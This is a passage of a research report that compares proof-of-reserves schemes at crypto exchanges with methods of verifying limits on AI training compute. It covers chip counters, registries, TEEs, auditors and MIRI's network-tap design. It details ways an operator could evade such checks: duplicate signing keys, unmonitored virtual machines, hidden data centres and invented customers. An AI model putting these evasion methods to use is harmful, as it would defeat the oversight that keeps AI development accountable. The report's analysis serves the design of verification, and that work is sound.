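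Hutahaean reported in *OKX Rilis Laporan PoR Ke-46, Amankan Aset 22,96 Miliar Dolar AS* that OKX's August 2026 report covered 22 coins and $22.96 billion in assets. Its reserves ranged from 101 per cent of customers' balances for ether to 111 per cent for bitcoin. MEXC (2026) claimed 318 per cent for bitcoin. A smaller exchange, Backpack, uses a scheme based on OKX's, which the security firm OtterSec helped to build. Exchanges are not obliged to keep publishing these reports, though. *Crypto.com's Proof-of-Reserves Gap Fuels Transparency Questions* (Smith, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Crypto.com's public report still showed balances from December 2022.

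These proofs hide individual customers but not the exchange's totals. Binance publishes customers' combined assets and debts for each coin, so any competitor can follow its business month by month. In October 2026, for example, its customers' XRP balances rose by 20.84 million to 2,516,373,182. A compute operator that reported this way would hide each chip's work but disclose its own exact total, which a threshold proof keeps private.

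### Borrowed coins and missing debts

A proof-of-reserves report covers a single moment. Binance takes its snapshot at midnight UTC on the first day of every month (Binance, 2023). An exchange that holds 70 coins and owes customers 85 could borrow 15 on the last day of the month, pass the check and return them the next day. The loan would not appear, because the only debts the proof counts are those owed to customers.

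COINTURK's *Binance, 6,3 milyar dolarlık saldırıdan sonra rezervlerini korudu* reports that attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance's wallets on 29 October 2026. The reserves report dated 31 October showed full backing for the ten most-traded coins because Binance had used its own funds to fill the gap. A limited search found no second account of the theft. If the account is accurate, customers' coins went missing between two snapshots, and the reports on either side would have looked normal.

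The reports also omit ordinary corporate debts. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) mentions salaries and assets pledged as collateral. Chainlink's *Exploring Proof of Solvency and Liability Verification Systems* adds that a proof of liabilities doesn't show which creditors would be paid first in a bankruptcy. Some reports leave out customer balances too. One Binance report covered only 31 tokens, according to BeInCrypto's *Binance Releases New Proof-of-Reserves Report With Some Tokens Missing*, although some customers held more than 300.

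No cryptographic proof can establish who owns the coins. Dagher and colleagues point out that an outside investor could let an exchange use its keys without intending to pay the exchange's customers. Even moving all the coins into one account would not help, because several parties can secretly share control of a single key. The Block's *Proof of Reserves*, an article otherwise favourable to Binance, concedes that exchanges can't prove exclusive control.

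### Customers who don't check

A zero-knowledge proof over a list of accounts is valid even if the exchange left some accounts off the list. OtterSec's *PoRv2* explains that Backpack's system therefore needs a Merkle tree, which lets each customer check that their own balance is included. The guarantee depends on customers making these checks.

In theory, a few checks are enough. If each customer has a 1 per cent chance of checking, an exchange that omits 69 accounts has an even chance of escaping notice:

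(1 − 0.01)⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5

If an exchange omits 500 accounts, its chance of going undetected falls to 0.7 per cent. But Jump Crypto argues that an exchange can predict who will check, because customers start the process on its website. It could then omit only people who have never checked. One or two complaints might not expose the exchange, since customers often misread old balances and it can blame them for the error.

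Jump Crypto calculated how many accounts an exchange could misreport with a 90 per cent chance of going undetected, again assuming that 1 per cent of customers check.

| How well the exchange can predict who checks | One complaint exposes it | It takes 50 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 accounts | 4,122 accounts |
| Almost perfectly | 1,054 accounts | 411,795 accounts |

Jump Crypto does not claim that these illustrative inputs describe any real exchange. Publishing the root before customers ask for their proofs prevents the worst version of the attack, in which the exchange takes a day to answer each request and secretly rebuilds the tree to include whoever asked. Jump Crypto also suggests moving the checks off the exchange's website, sending every customer a proof automatically, and having auditors pose as ordinary customers.

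A customer who finds an error may still be unable to prove it. Customers log in with passwords and don't sign their orders, so they have no cryptographic evidence of what their balance should be. Dagher and colleagues note that a customer with a grudge could also make a false complaint, and the proof wouldn't show who was right. They expect resolving such disputes to require legal regulation.

### Two ways to hide a debt from Binance's circuit

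On 14 February 2023, four days after Binance released its zero-knowledge system, the security firm Hacken found that the circuit did not check whether prices were within a sensible range. The circuit compared each customer's assets with their debts at published prices, so without this check a single coin with an enormous price could cover almost any debt (Hacken, 2023). The false price would normally have been visible, but an exchange could have changed it inside one batch without anyone noticing. By filling that batch with 864 invented customers who owed huge amounts, the exchange could have lowered its apparent liabilities. Hacken published a demonstration, and Binance adopted its fix.

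Enrico Bottazzi, a researcher at Privacy Scaling Explorations, described a weakness in the rule itself, according to ForkLog's *Expert Identifies Vulnerability in Binance's Reserve Audit Mechanism* (May 2024). An exchange could invent a customer who owned an obscure token worth $1 million and owed $900,000 in bitcoin. The account would pass the check because its net value was positive, but it would make the exchange's bitcoin liabilities appear $900,000 lower. If customers withdrew their bitcoin, the exchange might not be able to sell the obscure token to pay them. Binance has since added fields to the circuit that record how much of each coin serves as collateral for a loan.

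A compute agreement could create the same weakness if it let operators deduct some calculations, such as those that chips repeat during training to save memory. An operator could invent repeated calculations to lower its total, just as an exchange could invent a borrower, and a range check on the net figure would not detect this.

### Warnings and replies

In March 2023, staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors in the United States, advised customers to use "extreme caution" with proof-of-reserves reports. Their advisory, *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), calls the reports "inherently limited", but it is staff opinion, not a rule. According to Accounting Today, in many of these engagements the crypto company's managers choose the procedures that the outside firm performs, and the firm gives no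 opinion on whether the reserves are adequate. The SEC, the US securities regulator, warns investors not to treat such work as a substitute for an audit under PCAOB standards.

The staff also objected that the reports do not cover liabilities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Audit Watchdog Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ on Crypto Reserve Reports* (2023). This objection is only partly true of systems like Binance's and OKX's, which add up customers' balances but leave out the companies' other debts. An accounting firm vouched for Binance's first report but soon stopped working for crypto companies, and Binance turned to proofs that customers can verify themselves.

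Binance says on its public *Proof of Reserves* page that it backs customers' assets at least one to one, keeps its corporate holdings on a separate ledger and has no debt. The proof doesn't cover the last two claims, so customers have to take the company's word for them. Binance has also published its code, which is how Hacken found the bug. OKX accepts that a snapshot shows only one point in time and presents regular reporting as the answer. Monthly reports make it harder to hide a lasting loss, because an exchange would have to borrow coins again every month.

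### How far the precedent applies to compute

The comparison below is an inference from the two designs and does not come from the literature on exchanges.

| | Exchange | Chip operator |
|---|---|---|
| Figure it may want to understate | What it owes customers | How much work its chips did |
| Source of the numbers | Its own database | Readings signed by the chips |
| Outside list to check against | None | The chip registry |
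| Who could notice an omission | Any customer | Cloud customers, for their own usage only |
| Effect of a convenient reporting date | It can borrow coins for a day | None, if the chips sign on time |

The sums and range proofs carry over directly to compute metering. Exchanges prove totals over far more accounts than any operator has chips, for about the price of a laptop. Their proofs are simpler, though, because they take balances from the exchange's database and don't check a signature for each one. An exchange can also borrow assets for a day to pass a reserve check, which has no equivalent in compute because a counter that only rises records all use between two readings.

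Completeness is the hard part in both cases. A cloud company could give its customers the same check that depositors have by publishing a tree of usage in which each customer can find its own entry. Large cloud customers might be better at checking than depositors in some ways, because they have invoices to compare and, as companies, could keep signing keys and countersign their usage every month. Those countersignatures would settle the disputes that exchanges can't.

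But a depositor whose balance is missing from the tree could lose money, while a developer that wants to train a model above the limit benefits if the cloud leaves out its usage. The cloud and the developer could agree to this, so the cloud would not have to guess which customers will stay silent.

Unlike an exchange, an operator that has to account for all its chips' work has a reason to invent customers, because it could assign a hidden training run to them. This is the reverse of Dave's negative balance, and a range check cannot detect it because every entry is positive. Real customers would not notice the extra entries, so the verifier would need evidence that every entry belongs to a real company.

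No outsider observes a cloud company's internal use of its chips. Suppose the chips did 100 units of work, 55 for customers and 45 to train the company's own model. If the company published a tree with a total of 55, every customer would find the right figure and every check on the tree would pass. The signed counters could expose the missing 45, because the coverage check requires a record from every chip in the registry, but neither check would detect work on chips missing from the registry.

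## What still has to be trusted

A threshold proof over chip counters rests on five assumptions that cryptography cannot check. It assumes that the counters measure what they are supposed to measure, that the signing keys stay inside the chips, that the chips' maker issued no duplicate keys, that the registry is complete, and that someone finds any chips outside it by other means. Bugs in proof systems and colluding servers add risks, but engineers can reduce those with better code and a better choice of servers. Relying less on the five assumptions takes inspections and probably new chips, because the assumptions are about hardware and people.

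### The counter

A counter could be wrong by mistake or by design. If it skipped 8-bit multiplications, for example, a chip that trained a model entirely in 8-bit numbers would report almost no work. Inspectors could catch such mistakes by running a job of known size on randomly chosen chips and comparing the counters with the expected total. This test would not expose firmware that counts correctly only during inspections.

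In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue for flexHEG, in which a separate component, the Guarantee Processor, would do the measuring without the verifier having to trust the rest of the hardware. They compare it to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far a car had been driven. They think a three-year public programme costing about $30 million could produce a mature prototype for industry to develop further.

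Detailed counters give better evidence but can reveal more about the workload. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that researchers have shown that performance counters can leak secrets from protected programs. A chip built for metering should therefore make only coarse totals readable from outside.

Checks from outside the chip don't depend on the counter. Kimpson (2026) used one such check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* and flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training. However, the check could miss hidden training if the operator had also trained during the baseline recording.

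### The signing keys

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out that a signature can be valid even if the key was stolen, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips.

Ammann and Dalrymple propose an enclosure that detects tampering, then wipes the chip's secrets and disables the chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that any seal will fully withstand a highly capable state in the near future. It therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the hardware while it is in use.

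Giving every chip its own key limits the damage from the theft of any one key. To hide a run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, an operator would need to falsify the records of about 3,900 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator had 100,000 chips, a random inspection of 100 would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one with falsified records, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering.

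The maker could also undermine the signatures without touching a chip. Companies such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia certify the keys in today's hardware. Gloria Z warns that anyone who can certify a key could produce valid reports without having the chip. An operator with a duplicate key could pass every check in a threshold proof by running the real chip at full speed while a computer elsewhere signed low readings for it.

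One remedy is to involve more parties, for example by requiring each usage record to be signed with both the maker's key and a key that the verifier installed. Another is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny, random differences between chips, so the maker doesn't have to choose or store one. Someone would still have to be present when each chip first produced its public key, because otherwise a computer emulating a chip could supply one.

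### The registry and the chips outside it

A registry would naturally start with chip makers, because they know how many chips they made and can list the public keys. Their sales records show the first buyer but may not show where a chip went after a resale. Clark's newsletter on AI research describes a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that proposes tracking shipments through both manufacturers and distributors.

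Customs data could confirm how many chips entered a country, but would miss smuggled chips and those a state makes for itself. Inspectors can check only the buildings they know about.

Comparing these sources would reveal gaps. Suppose makers sold a million chips to buyers in one country and inspectors could account for 985,000. The other 15,000 might be broken, in storage or in transit, or they might be running in a hidden data centre, where they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about eight days. An agreement could count ten broken chips as running at their peak rate, but not 15,000 missing ones, because their assumed total for a month would be 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the limit for a single run.

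Inspectors should pick random entries from the registry and ask to see those chips, which would expose chips that the operator had moved or sold. They should also pick random chips in the data centre and look them up in the registry, which would expose unregistered ones. By the sampling arithmetic in *A system overview*, 300 checks without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the entries are false. In a registry of a million chips, nearly 10,000 entries could still be false. Lowering that limit to 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks without a failure.

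Inspecting known sites does not reveal unknown ones. A verifier would need production figures from chip factories, electricity data, satellite images or informants to find those. The survey of enforcement methods discussed earlier could not rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 chips, so unknown sites are probably the largest gap in any limit on total compute, and every method compared below has this gap.

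### Why rival states may reject each other's chips

If American chips in an American data centre signed records for a Chinese verifier, China would have to trust that an American company, subject to American law, had not issued duplicate keys or built in a way to lower the count. The United States would have the same doubts about Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. It might trust records signed by American chips in a Chinese data centre, but China could fear that those chips were sending out secrets.

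*A system overview* recommends that researchers put little effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. It cites an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a chip by altering how a factory treated the silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope could hardly detect it. In nuclear arms control, three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust produced only extremely simple chips.

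Supporters of new hardware hope that open designs like flexHEG's will help. Gloria Z points to existing open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, some of which are already in commercial products. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and Gloria Z accepts that manufacturing and supply chains are still opaque.

### An auditor under secrecy rules

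The oldest way to check private records is to show them to an auditor who promises to keep them confidential. The auditor can ask questions, interpret unusual cases and notice things the formulas leave out. The operator needs no cryptography, and a domestic regulator could rely on professional penalties to discourage leaks.

An auditor who replaces a zero-knowledge proof still needs reliable evidence. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The operator could have edited its logs, so the auditor would need the same signed counters and chip registry that the proof relies on.

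Trusting an auditor with the logs may be good enough for a company and its own government. But two rival states would struggle to agree on an auditor, and neither could make the auditor forget what the logs showed. A leak might also go unnoticed until the rival used the information.

### Running the checks inside a TEE

Gloria Z wrote the case for TEEs during a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. The argument starts from services that companies including Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already built to run AI models in confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory, so the company that owns the hardware shouldn't be able to read the data.

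Before a user's app sends a message, it asks for an attestation and checks that the service is running the expected software. An auditor could make the same check without seeing any messages. If the approved software also had to record the compute used by each job and add a summary to a tamper-evident log, the auditor would have a usage record that the operator couldn't quietly edit. Companies have a commercial reason to improve this technology because customers want privacy, so regulators could build on it.

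If a TEE ran only the five checks of a threshold proof, the program would be short and easier to review than a service that runs a large AI model. Gloria Z raises several objections to relying on TEEs:

- *Uncounted work.* An attestation covers one virtual machine, and the operator could start another on the same hardware without any monitoring. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, Gloria Z estimates, 1 per cent of the computing power would be enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days.
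- *Settings outside the attestation.* An operator could change what approved software does if the attestation left out a setting that affects it. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this risk when it audited WhatsApp's design.
- *Changes after launch.* An attestation usually describes the software as it started, and an attacker who took over the operating system could alter it later.
- *Trust in the maker.* The TEE's keys come from a hardware company, so anyone who can certify false keys can also forge attestations.

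Gloria Z considers most of the security problems fixable through testing and more transparent designs. The two problems without a settled solution are accounting for all compute and having to trust the companies that certify the keys. A threshold proof over chip counters also has both problems. If the verifier already trusts one company to make the AI chips, a TEE from the same company adds little new risk. A TEE from a second company adds another maker that could forge the result, a risk that a zero-knowledge proof would avoid.

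### MIRI's low-trust design

*A system overview*, a working paper from MIRI's technical governance team, describes a system meant to work without any processor that both sides trust. It assumes two hostile states, each working with all its companies and able to mount the most advanced cyberattacks. It also assumes that each would cheat only if it expected to go undetected. If a state gained 10 units by cheating and lost 100 by being caught, a detection chance above 10 per cent would be enough to deter it.

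The system collects evidence from network cables instead of chip counters:

1. *Capture.* Devices called network taps copy the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside network. They hash it using fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram.
2. *Commitment.* An optical splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
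3. *Storage.* The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a list of the jobs it claims to have run.
4. *Challenge.* The verifier later chooses a random selection of hashes.
5. *Evaluation.* The operator loads the matching data into an isolated site inside its own data centre. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the claimed work and check it against the rules.
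6. *Release.* A result leaves the site only if the computers agree, and both sides see it.

The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones with no digital logic. One kind of splitter, for example, is made of optical fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The verifier's own computer can use a fast, untrusted AI chip for the heavy computation. It gives the chip the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

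The design should work with existing AI chips and mostly off-the-shelf parts. It is meant to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. But every site needs guards, sensors and inspections to make sure no data bypasses the taps. The verifier's computers handle model weights and customer data inside the isolated site, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. A dishonest verifier could also deliberately make its computer report disagreements, each of which could reveal one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

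Large training runs are harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside network. The taps would have to cover a much larger area or sample very fast internal links. The taps don't count operations, so to enforce a compute limit, the verifier would have to compare the work it confirmed with what the chips could have done. The working paper leaves that comparison to research not yet published.

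### Why MIRI's design puts proofs second

*A system overview* calls the isolated site its tentative "plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs its "plan B", partly because the proofs require heavy computation and GPU rounding complicates them, as it does training proofs. Most current proof systems also reveal the model's structure, such as its number of layers. Ammann and Dalrymple make a similar point about computation, and add that operators could easily bypass monitoring that is not based in hardware.

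The working paper also proposes enforcing rules beyond a compute limit, such as requiring approval of AI systems before use and banning certain uses. It says totals of training compute would probably be too coarse to catch covert development. An isolated site can run new programs on old evidence, including AI systems that check a model's answers for forbidden uses. It would be much harder to write a proof that an answer didn't help someone commit fraud.

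The working paper's arithmetic supports using proofs on a random sample of answers. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, 100 GPUs working at zkLLM's speed could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers daily. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules. That limit would still allow almost five million rule-breaking answers a day. If the current trend continued, a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs, but those 1,000 GPUs would be only half a per cent of the fleet.

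Proofs also protect the operator better, because none of the verifier's machines handles the operator's data, and the operator would not have to worry about what a rival's computer was doing inside its building.

The objection that proofs take too much compute does not apply to a simple limit on total use, because checking signed counters takes only a few core-hours. The harder problem is trusting the chips that sign the counters. A state could use a counter proof without taps if it trusted the chips, but otherwise it would need taps however it checked the evidence.

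The two plans also share some equipment. The June 2026 design for proving training runs uses a device on the network cables for the same purpose as MIRI's taps. States could therefore start with an isolated site and switch to proofs as the proofs improved, without replacing the taps. The stored hashes would still make any change to the old evidence detectable.

### What the new evidence standards cover

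Companies are starting to agree on common formats for evidence signed by hardware. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over one such format, TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. TRACE is mainly for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks.

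A TRACE record ties together the hardware, the software, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. The example record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a hash of the model's weights, a measurement of the running software and the number of tool calls. The record has no field for operations or busy hours, so nobody could add up such records to get a compute total.

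Even with such a field, a TRACE record would describe only its own job. An operator could run another job without a record, and the verifier would need a chip registry and a counter to detect it. TRACE also depends on keys from the hardware makers, which is the problem rival states would find hardest to accept.

The format is still a developer preview. The Linux Foundation said the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed that statement.

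A separate OPAQUE standard keeps a model's weights encrypted until a computer proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The public version has 91 tests, but according to Help Net Security, they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the software follows the standard but doesn't show that any particular chip is genuine.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has drafted a framework for verifying confidential-computing systems continuously instead of only when they start. It covers hardware, operating systems, AI workloads and the connections between them. The framework could help with software that changes after launch, but it would not cover the operator's uncounted chips.

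### Trust, leaks and failures compared

The comparison assumes that each method works as designed. All of them also depend on finding the chips that nobody declared.

| Method | Whom one must trust | What leaks | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof over chip counters | The chip maker, whoever compiles the registry, and the reviewers of the proof software | One "yes" per period | The proof is valid but the total is false |
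| Proof of a declared training run | The reviewers of the proof software, and whoever installs and guards the network device | The run's total operations, in the current design | An undeclared run takes place on another cluster |
| Secure aggregation across operators | The sources of each operator's figures, and at least one server that keeps its shares private | The joint total, which a small group can use to work out a member's share | The servers secretly combine their shares, or one operator's figure is false |
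| Auditor under secrecy rules | The auditor, and the source of the logs | Everything the auditor sees, to the auditor | Secrets reach a rival, or the auditor approves edited logs |
| Checks inside a TEE | The makers of the TEE and the AI chips, and the reviewers of the software | The agreed result, plus anything that escapes through attacks on the hardware | A forged attestation looks genuine, or work runs outside the TEE |
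| MIRI's network taps and isolated site | Each side's own computers, the guards and inspectors, and simple optical parts | The agreed result, plus up to one bit for each deliberate fault | The computers disagree, which both sides notice, or data bypasses the taps, which they may not |
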